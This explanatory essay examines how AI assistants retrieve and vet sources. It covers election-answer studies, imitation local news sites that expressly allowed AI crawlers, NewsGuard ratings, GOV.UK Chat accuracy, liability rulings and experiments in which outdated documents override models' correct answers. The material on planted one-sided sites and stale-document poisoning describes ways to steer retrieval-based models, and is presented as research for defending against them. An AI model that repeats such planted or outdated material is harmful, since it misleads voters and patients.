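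A paywall can have a similar effect. If the local newspaper charges for the councillor's column, the assistant may get the library's free statement in full but only the column's headline. Paywalls don't block everything, because copies of articles appear elsewhere. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that several of eight search tools seemed to bypass publishers' refusals to let them crawl, and that the tools cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. Licensing deals also give assistants access to some paywalled articles.

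Access can also end abruptly. Starting on 14 August 2026, the share of ChatGPT's answers in which Reddit appeared fell from 12.6% to 1.7% in about 48 hours. Searchable found that ChatGPT's requests for Reddit pages fell by only 25%, while the number of pages it read fell by 87%, which suggests a loss of access rather than a change in ranking. The size of the drop varied between Searchable's data suppliers. People who relied on ChatGPT for others' experiences of a product or medicine lost most of one large source.

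### What five models read about the Senate races

The most detailed evidence on how these steps combine comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five leading models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the vote. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for each combination of model, race and day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to select the information a voter needed.

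The models went looking for different things.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it used most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | The New York Times |

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Over half of Claude's citations were to news, and much of the rest were to Wikipedia and polls. Claude almost never cited a government or campaign site. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

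GPT's users therefore got a lot of what candidates say about themselves, while Claude's users got what journalists write about the race, including who is ahead. Both can be accurate, but people disagree about whether an election guide should focus on policy or on the contest, so this is a value choice. It came from how each company built its model and search tool, not from anyone running a website or a library.

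Most pairs of models that answered the same question on the same day shared less than a tenth of their sources. Some of that difference may be chance, since the same model can cite different pages when someone asks it the same question twice. Duplication may also contribute, because Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles and two models could have read the same report at different addresses. Different sources also needn't produce different answers, as the comparison of Truth Social with Perplexity suggested. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models during Japan's election that year. All five models converged on the Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning views.

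Miyazaki and Thompson used only one wording, and wording seems to matter a great deal. Evertune, a company that monitors how AI models describe brands, found in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on its midterm prompts were independent sites, mainly news outlets. That is hard to reconcile with GPT taking over 40% of its citations from governments and campaigns, unless the prompts required different kinds of information. If a voter had asked "Who is winning in Texas?", every model would presumably have cited polls.

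Citations also don't show what voters came to believe. Voters may skip the links, distrust the answer or have already made up their minds. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that social, economic and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI-generated content does. An answer a voter asked for may be more persuasive than propaganda they didn't look for, but the Senate study didn't measure persuasion.

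### What gets in when nobody vets the sources

A curator who came across The Alaska Independent would probably look up its owner before adding it to a corpus. It belongs to American Independent Media, a left-leaning publisher, and its rival The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. Both cover Alaska's Senate race, and voters can't tell from the names who owns them or what the owners' politics are.

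NewsGuard, a company that sells disputed reliability ratings of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve partisan news sites, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the audit in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

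ChatGPT cited these sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other five chatbots in between. These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so the smaller differences mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, which gave the search tools more pages to match.

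NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its prompts also involved the sites it was looking for, so 48.2% is not an estimate of how often partisan sites appear in election answers generally. The finding that the chatbots almost never gave warnings is more solid, because it concerns what they did after citing a site.

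A month later NPR, the American public broadcaster, put 37 questions about candidates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of imitation local news sites, most of which promote Democrats, in 19 of its answers. Gemini cited none of them, although it declined seven of the questions, and none appeared on Google's first page of results.

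One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan. NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Beacon. NPR couldn't find out who runs the network. All 37 sites went up on 15 September, and all but one had been registered within an eight-minute period. While reputable newspapers were blocking AI crawlers, these sites expressly allowed them, presented many articles as questions and answers, and provided a plain-text list of their contents.

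According to NPR, most of the sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as voting records, so a fact-checker might find little to correct. This is close to what Yang and colleagues did when they added accurate, one-sided documents to a corpus, except that here a stranger added them. The formula for the share of added documents, n / (N + n), also shows why small races are easy targets. If 24 other articles discuss a House candidate's plans, 16 new ones make up 40% of the total. If 10,000 articles discuss a presidential candidate's plans, the same 16 make up 0.16%. (The 24 and the 10,000 are invented.)

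OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". Before this reply, NPR had run each question only once. It then repeated one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. NPR couldn't identify the Beacon's owner, so a voter would have little basis for judging it as a source.

Google may have done better partly because it intervened. Earlier in October, at least one of the sites had reached Google's first page, above the established election reference Ballotpedia, and Google said it had acted on a policy violation. Acting was probably right, but it was also an editorial decision about which sites deserve to be found. It didn't make Google's tools safe in general. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods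 from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

### Official sources: caution or deference?

The obvious defence against such sites is to prefer official ones, and ChatGPT seems to do so. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, describes another study by Searchable. Searchable asked five AI assistants 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, using 30,000 prompts in all. The subjects included crime, planning, roads, council decisions and sport.

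ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Waugh also reports that local newspapers received 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations and national ones 18.8%. The 0.9% and 21.2% figures can't share a base, and the second is probably a share of news citations only. Even so, national papers were cited almost as often as local ones on local questions, and only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most cited news sources. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. Searchable sells advice on appearing in AI answers, so it benefits if publishers worry about being left out.

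For many of these questions, the council is the best source. It knows when a road will close, and a newspaper would only repeat what it said. The same is true of election officials and voting rules. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* criticises ChatGPT and Google's AI for connecting voters with authoritative election information less than half the time, so by that standard the assistants rely on officials too little.

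But a council's page is a poor guide to whether the council decided well. It may record that the council ended late fines but omit that the vote was narrow, and a police force's website is unlikely to cover complaints against its officers. Part of a local reporter's job is to report what these pages leave out. If the library let its assistant search the web and the model looked for an official statement, a patron who asked why the fines ended would get the library's reasons and miss the column. The patron would have got the same answer from the closed corpus that a technician set up without thinking.

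Search Engine Journal suggests that OpenAI may be using "site:" searches to filter out spam, but says the reason could be cost, since checking a few known domains is cheaper than judging the open web. It also reports that ChatGPT tends to send factual queries to official pages and requests for opinions to reviews and Reddit. This rule is sensible for road closures and restaurants but works badly for "Why did the library end late fines?", which sounds factual though its answer is disputed. Preferring official sources is cautious when the question is what an institution has done or requires, but it means deferring to one side when the institution is a party to the argument. The British study mixed both kinds of question, so its totals don't separate caution from deference.

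### Open search or a curated collection?

A search might find documents that curators miss. It also finds last night's news and handles questions that nobody at the library expected. A council that wanted the column gone could pressure its own librarian, but would have little influence over a search engine.

The Senate study gives this argument some support, because models with so few sources in common can't all be passing on one company's selection. Variety across assistants also makes it harder for anyone to control what the whole electorate reads. But it helps individual voters less, because most of them probably ask only one assistant and have no way of knowing that another would have opened with the polls.

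With curation, someone has read the documents and can take responsibility for them. Curation can also be popular. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Participants who used a chatbot based on nonpartisan sources rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. The experiment is good evidence that voters will accept a curated guide, but weaker evidence that the guide was balanced. People can't easily notice what a collection lacks, and a user of Truth Search AI might also call it unbiased.

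Curation seems better when mistakes are harmful and the good sources are few and well known, as with voting deadlines or the library's 60-day rule. Open search is better when nobody could list the relevant documents beforehand, or when the operator is itself a party to the dispute. The library faces both situations, so it could answer questions about borrowing from its own pages and let the assistant search more widely when a patron asks about a council decision.

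An operator that opens its assistant to the web can check which sites it draws on by asking it users' most common questions several times each and looking up who owns the sites it returns. NPR's test used 37 questions and took two days.

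## Who checks that the documents are right?

Finding out who owns a website tells an operator something about the publisher, but not whether a given page is right or whether the assistant has used it correctly. Different people usually do these checks.

| Check | Who usually does it | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the publisher reputable? | Librarians, ratings companies, search engines | A good publisher's bad page |
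| Is the document accurate? | Editors, peer reviewers, fact-checkers | Errors they missed, and anything that changed afterwards |
| Does the passage support the assistant's claim? | Software, or a user who follows the link | A claim that matches a false or incomplete passage |
| Is the answer as a whole right? | Subject experts reading a sample | Questions outside the sample, and facts the user left out |

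The library's assistant could pass every check except the last if the retriever found only the first half of the loan rules. The library is a reputable publisher, its rules are accurate, and the passage does say that the library no longer charges late fines. But if the assistant tells a patron that there is nothing to pay, the patron will still get a bill after 60 days, under the half of the rules that the retriever missed.

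AI assistants can give bad answers even when they draw on reputable publishers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC analysed 3,000 answers to news questions from assistants including ChatGPT and Gemini, and 81% had some kind of problem, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. The sources an assistant cites may also not support what it says. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* describes a Stanford-led study from April 2025 in which between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. That range includes responses with only one unsupported statement, and the models tested are now old.

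### A fact-checker's archive as a corpus

The clearest evidence that curation helps comes from political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already judged. The models had to match PolitiFact's choice from six labels, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

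The researchers scored each label with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (how often the model was right when it used the label) and recall R (how many of the claims with that label it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model labels 100 claims "False", PolitiFact agrees on 60 of them, and PolitiFact rated 80 claims "False" in all, then the model's precision (P) is 0.60, its recall (R) is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67 for that label. The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels.

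Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the three, six or nine that best matched each claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 0.89. Across all the models, the summaries raised scores by an average of 233%. Extra reasoning helped much less, adding 0.06 on average where it helped at all.

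The 233% figure looks large partly because the starting scores were low. For GPT-4o, web search alone added 0.50 and the archive added another 0.16, so search accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. It helped that 46% of the model's answers linked to the PolitiFact article with the verdict on the claim. Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page, did worse with search than without it.

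These scores may not measure truth. Every summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer key. The right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so a model could score very well by finding it and copying the verdict. If PolitiFact had made a mistake, a model would have gained a point for repeating it and lost one for catching it. The test measures how well models reproduce the labels of professional fact-checkers, which is how DeVerna and colleagues describe the task.

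Some PolitiFact verdicts are more open to dispute than others. PolitiFact rated "False" the claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and nobody who checks is likely to disagree. But its "Mostly False" rating for Mike Pence's claim that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's depends on which features of the laws one compares. Two careful fact-checkers could differ by a label or more, and on a six-point scale such a difference can count as an error. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the only options were true and false.

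A better test of truth would remove the verdicts and leave only the evidence, or use one fact-checker's articles with another's answer key. Even then, the archive would help only with claims that somebody has already checked, not with a remark a politician made this morning.

The experiment shows that a model uses good material well when given it, which is useful to operators whose users repeatedly ask the same questions. An operator who gives a model PolitiFact's archive should tell users that they are getting PolitiFact's judgments.

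### Real references and wrong readings

In medicine, researchers have mostly checked whether an assistant's references exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, the search engine for doctors that licenses medical journals. They examined all 4,979 references it returned, confirmed none as fabricated, and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

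General models have done far worse at this. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, 27% of GPT's citations and 50% of Grok's were fabricated, many with plausible authors and page numbers. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Most of ChatGPT's were vague mentions of guidelines, and five were fabricated. A system that cites documents it has just retrieved has little opportunity to invent a title, unlike a model writing from memory.

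But a real paper may not say what the answer claims. Lotan and colleagues state that they didn't test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's clinical claims. This is harder to check because someone has to read the papers, and a doctor with a patient waiting won't read 33 of them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations published between 2024 and 2026, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but it lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the limitations. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline answers and was less consistent on complex cases. It also often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them, so a doctor who was already wrong might become more confident.

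In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Results from searches in the United States matched management guidelines better than results from elsewhere. This is only a hint, because the study had just 80 ratings, made by its own authors, but it is consistent with the concern that a corpus built around American journals serves American patients best.

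Comparisons of whole answers have so far contradicted each other. According to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by the medical AI vendor iatroX, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine found that GPT, Gemini and Claude beat OpenEvidence on every evaluation it ran, and a preprint weeks later found OpenEvidence ahead on every dimension. OpenEvidence's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, told Spichak (2026) that the Nature Medicine comparison had an obvious data contamination problem, meaning that the general models might have seen the test questions in training. The preprint used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, according to the abstract quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. These are more realistic than exam questions, but they come from people who had already decided that OpenEvidence was the right tool for answering them.

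In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which scores how much certainty each cited study provides. Pennic (2026) reports that EvidenceGrade adapts GRADE, the method used for World Health Organization guidelines, so that a small observational study no longer looks as strong as a randomised trial. This improves the check on documents, but an answer can still be wrong about what a strong trial found.

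### Outsourcing the check to a ratings company

Few operators can vet thousands of publishers themselves, so some may pay a company such as NewsGuard to do it. A NewsGuard audit found chatbots citing partisan sites before the midterms. In May, NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension to work inside ChatGPT and Gemini, but only subscribers can use it. The extension's scores appear after the assistant has chosen its sources, so they can warn a reader about an answer but can't improve it.

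Journalists at NewsGuard score each site out of 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion and discloses its viewpoint | 12.5 |
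| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

Before publishing a failing mark, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment, and it explains each score in a written "Nutrition Label".

Conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of bias. In June 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* pointed out that NewsGuard gives China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, a score of 44.5 and the conservative American outlet Newsmax a score of 20. The Free Beacon also found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers gave money to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and six gave to Republicans.

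NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, called the comparison cherry-picked because Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily. He said that Newsmax had published enough false claims to fail the 22-point criterion and that China Daily had not. In a reply to a regulator, NewsGuard (2024) had noted that Fox News scored higher than the liberal channel MSNBC, and the Washington Examiner higher than the New York Times.

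Nearly all of the gap comes from that one judgment. If China Daily had failed the criterion too, it would have 22.5 points, about the same as Newsmax. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and Skibinski conceded that China's control of information could make some of China Daily's false claims impossible to disprove. He thinks this standard is better than guessing. But it lets a government protect its own newspaper's score by suppressing the evidence against it, which is a weakness in the scale.

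The broader charge of bias has less support. *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (Complexity Science Hub, 2025) reports that researchers examined ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and thought an inherent bias against conservative sources unlikely. Right-leaning American sites scored lower, which the researchers attributed to the many small partisan sites without editorial standards. They also found that NewsGuard had missed almost no sites with substantial traffic, and those it missed didn't lean one way. But judging sites by NewsGuard's criteria can't show whether the criteria are fair. Other raters largely agree with NewsGuard, but that evidence has the same limit as agreement with PolitiFact.

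The criterion on opinion leaves the most room for politics, because someone has to decide which outlets have a viewpoint to disclose. The Free Beacon lost 12.5 points for not declaring its conservative perspective, so it is a party to the dispute. In an earlier article, *Self-Anointed Media Gatekeeper Lowers 'Free Beacon' Quality Rating After Critical News Coverage*, it complained of a cut from 87.5 to 80 that followed its critical reporting. It did, however, find a problem with NewsGuard's review. NewsGuard had accused it of a false claim about medical software and voter registration, but withdrew the example after seeing the web pages behind the story. Skibinski maintained that the claim was still unproven and that the example had never affected the score.

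It is unclear how much these ratings influence AI companies. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't train models on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. Skibinski said the only NewsGuard data AI companies license is on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources.

The ratings determine what one assistant can retrieve. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which retrieves from only 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources the company has rated. It excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign power, or scores below 60. China Daily and Newsmax both fail, so how they compare with each other doesn't matter here. The threshold matters more, and researchers at Complexity Science Hub advise against dividing sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy because a small change in the database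 can move many of them across the line. NewsGuard also shares revenue equally with the publishers that the chatbot cites, so it now has a financial interest in the success of outlets it rates.

NewsGuard says the leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. Its researchers got a more reassuring result when they worked with the public broadcaster NPR on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The title of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although the AI summaries in some search engines warranted more caution. The two tests used different questions, but it also matters to buyers that NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it reports.

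### The government's case against NewsGuard

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its journalism. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* lists earlier statements by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, including one that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

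In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson rejects the charge of retaliation. He writes that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain outlets. He adds that the demand sent to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding, that some recipients did nothing like NewsGuard's work, and that NewsGuard hadn't shown that it had changed anything it published.

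The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026 after settling with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. It alleged that the agencies had colluded on common standards for "misinformation" and that firms like NewsGuard used that label to cut off funding for disfavoured political views. MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety Under Guise Of Fighting 'Censorship'* quotes the settlement, which stops the agencies from directing advertising by "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics established or set by a third party", and reports NewsGuard's reply that it doesn't work with the agencies that signed. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six biggest groups.

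Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a judge refused NewsGuard an injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, and that an appeals court has since questioned its lawyer about that harm. *A First Amendment Win*, from the free-market think tank R Street, describes the FTC's demand as harassment of a private company for its opinions.

Competition law can properly forbid rivals from agreeing on a blacklist. But the settlement also restricts how each agency, acting alone, may use journalistic ratings unless a client asks for them, and that is much harder to justify as a remedy for collusion. The dispute is about advertising, and none of these orders stops an AI company from using ratings, though the dispute may make a company hesitate to use them.

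### GOV.UK Chat and its reviewers

The operator of GOV.UK Chat has published who tests the system and how often it is wrong. The system's sources are government guidance pages, so checking the publisher is trivial. Content designers and subject experts from the Government Digital Service and other departments review answers against six criteria. One is groundedness, meaning that a response keeps strictly to the retrieved content. Factual accuracy and factual completeness are separate criteria. Language models also grade answers, and specialists from the AI Security Institute and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence try to make the system misbehave.

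According to a 2024 official blog post quoted by GPSJ, early tests of GOV.UK Chat produced inaccurate answers and a few invented ones. In two later public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question.

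The system also answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Declining the rest may be the right choice, since a refusal does less harm than a wrong figure. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot fully launched in May 2026, according to Civil Service World. If each of them asked one in-scope question, roughly 50,000 would get an answer that fell short in some way.

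The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, put common tax questions to the chatbot that same month. Its test was smaller, but it found lower reliability on tax than the official 90%, Tax Adviser reports. LITRG warns that using only government guidance doesn't make the answers accurate or complete. When asked whether a person with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people, the chatbot said no. That could be right, but the rule depends on total taxable income, and the person might also have had income from savings or a job.

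Comparing that answer with the guidance might not reveal the problem, because the missing fact is about the user. A tax adviser would have asked about other income. By the time of LITRG's test, the Government Digital Service had enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification of ambiguous questions, but this question didn't look ambiguous.

The two results needn't conflict, because the 90% covers all topics together and tax is one of the hardest. A separate figure for each topic would be more useful to users. Like the PolitiFact experiment, the official test uses its source's own content as the standard, in this case GOV.UK's, so an answer that repeats an error from a guidance page can still pass.

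### Who answers for a wrong answer?

The best-known ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's bereavement fare page, which said the discount couldn't be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused him the discount.

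Air Canada's chatbot linked to an accurate page on the airline's own website, but its answer contradicted that page. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, and it awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Nobody told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

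Under this reasoning, giving users a link and asking them to double-check does little to protect an operator. GOV.UK Chat does both. These steps are still good practice, but when an institution explains its own rules, people would double-check with that same institution.

A warning helped the company more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The rulings don't conflict, because Walters sued for defamation, while Moffatt sued for money lost by relying on an answer.

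Open web search makes responsibility harder to assign, because the publisher, the search engine and the model's developer may all be different companies. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says the claim did not appear in the pages cited beside it. If that is right, checking the publishers would not have revealed the error.

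Liability gives operators a reason to check answers, but a weak one for everyday mistakes. Moffatt recovered about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Few people would go to a tribunal over that amount, and people who never find out that an answer was wrong can't complain.

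## What happens when the documents go out of date?

A document can pass every check when it enters a corpus and still lead to wrong answers a year later. Such a document is stale, meaning it was correct when written but no longer applies. Suppose the city library used to bill patrons for an overdue book after 30 days, then extended the period to 60. If a copy of the old rules stays in the index, the assistant can still retrieve it and tell patrons they have 30 days.

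### Why similarity doesn't identify the current version

The two versions of the rule differ by one number:

- "We bill you for the book after 30 days."
- "We bill you for the book after 60 days."

A patron asks, "After how many days do you bill me for a book?" The simplest way to turn these sentences into vectors is to count words. Each version has nine different words and the question has eleven. Each version shares six words with the question (after, days, you, bill, for, book), so the cosine similarity for both is

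6 / (√9 × √11) = 0.60

An embedding model will usually give the two versions slightly different scores, but the difference doesn't depend on which rule is in force. Xu (2026) makes this point with the same change from 30 to 60 days in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A patron who remembers the old rule can make things worse by asking, "Is it still 30 days?", because the old version contains that number and may well score higher.

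Xu built an artificial collection of 60 workplace policies, such as parental leave and expense limits, each in four versions with different figures. A system that chose the passage most similar to the question picked an outdated version for 35% of the questions about current policy. For questions about a past date, it found the right version once in 60 tries. A score that combined similarity with dates raised overall accuracy from 31% to 67%. Xu generated the policies from templates, so the versions were unusually alike, and a real collection would probably produce fewer mix-ups. But Zhang, Xue and colleagues also report in *MRAG* that standard retrievers often struggle with questions that require reasoning about time.

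### How often an outdated document overrides a correct answer

If the retriever passes on an outdated document, the model may have learned the current answer in training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested how often models still give that answer. It used 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one medical case, doctors had routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, until later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In a legal case, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled its *Chevron* decision, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

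Each model first answered a question with no documents. It then answered again after reading a one-line statement of the old guidance, with its year. The poisoning rate is

poisoning rate = correct answers lost after reading the outdated statement / correct answers without it

If a model gets 50 of 80 questions right on its own and then gets 20 of those 50 wrong when given the document, its rate is 40%. The rate leaves out the 30 questions the model got wrong on its own, so it measures only the document's harm.

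Ahmed and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the results for two small models on medical questions:

| Model | Correct answers lost, neutral prompt | Correct answers lost, told to follow the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 19 of 51 (37%) | 38 of 51 (75%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 16 of 53 (30%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

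Instructions like GOV.UK Chat's make answers more faithful to the documents, but they also make the model less likely to correct an outdated document.

Telling the model to rely on its memory instead wouldn't solve the problem. On recent medical reversals, twelve models answering without documents were right between 61% and 90% of the time. When six open models were given the current document and told to follow it, they corrected at least 97% of their own mistakes and lost none of their correct answers. But they gave outdated documents much of the same trust.

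With the instruction, poisoning rates (the share of correct answers lost) for four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had both the highest rate, losing 58 of 64 correct answers in medicine, and the lowest, losing 7 of 42 in software.

GPT-5.5 was also misled by outdated statements, despite its broad knowledge. On its own, it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, but a single outdated statement overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 16 of 79 in other fields. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 was instructed to follow the document, which matters because that instruction roughly doubled the rates for the two small models.

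These rates don't predict how often a deployed assistant will go wrong. The researchers put the outdated statement into the prompt with no current document beside it, whereas a real retriever might find the current version, both versions or neither. Many of the models are also old (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024), and newer ones may be less likely to repeat outdated statements. The experiment does show that an operator can't count on a model's own knowledge to correct for documents that haven't been kept up to date.

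### Why a date is not enough

A possible fix is to show the model how old the document is. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. For each reversal, they gave the model the same old guidance in two prompts. In one, the question came from a time when the guidance still applied, and in the other, it came from after the change. The prompts were otherwise identical.

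They measured how much more often the model gave the old answer while it was still right than after it had become wrong. A gap of 1 means the model switched every time, and 0 means the date made no difference. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
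|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The year on a document shows when it was written, but not whether its advice still applies. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, and a model that sees only those two years has to rely on its training to determine whether the guideline has been replaced. If the text states the period during which the guidance applies, the model only has to check whether the date in question falls within that period.

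Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation inside the two large models. When they copied a model's internal representation of the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer largely followed the copied date. Some of the same components also helped the model compare ordinary dates and numbers. This part of the study used 20 selected questions per model, so its result is narrower than the one in the table.

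The small models often failed even when they were shown the end date, and recognising a document as old didn't always stop them from using it. When asked directly, the small Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it had to answer questions using the outdated recommendations, it still got 35 of 53 wrong.

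For the library, this means the generator has to receive the validity period. A line at the top of the loan rules that reads "In force until 31 March" doesn't help if it ends up in a different passage from the 30-day limit. The operator can avoid this by attaching the validity period to every passage.

### Retracted studies

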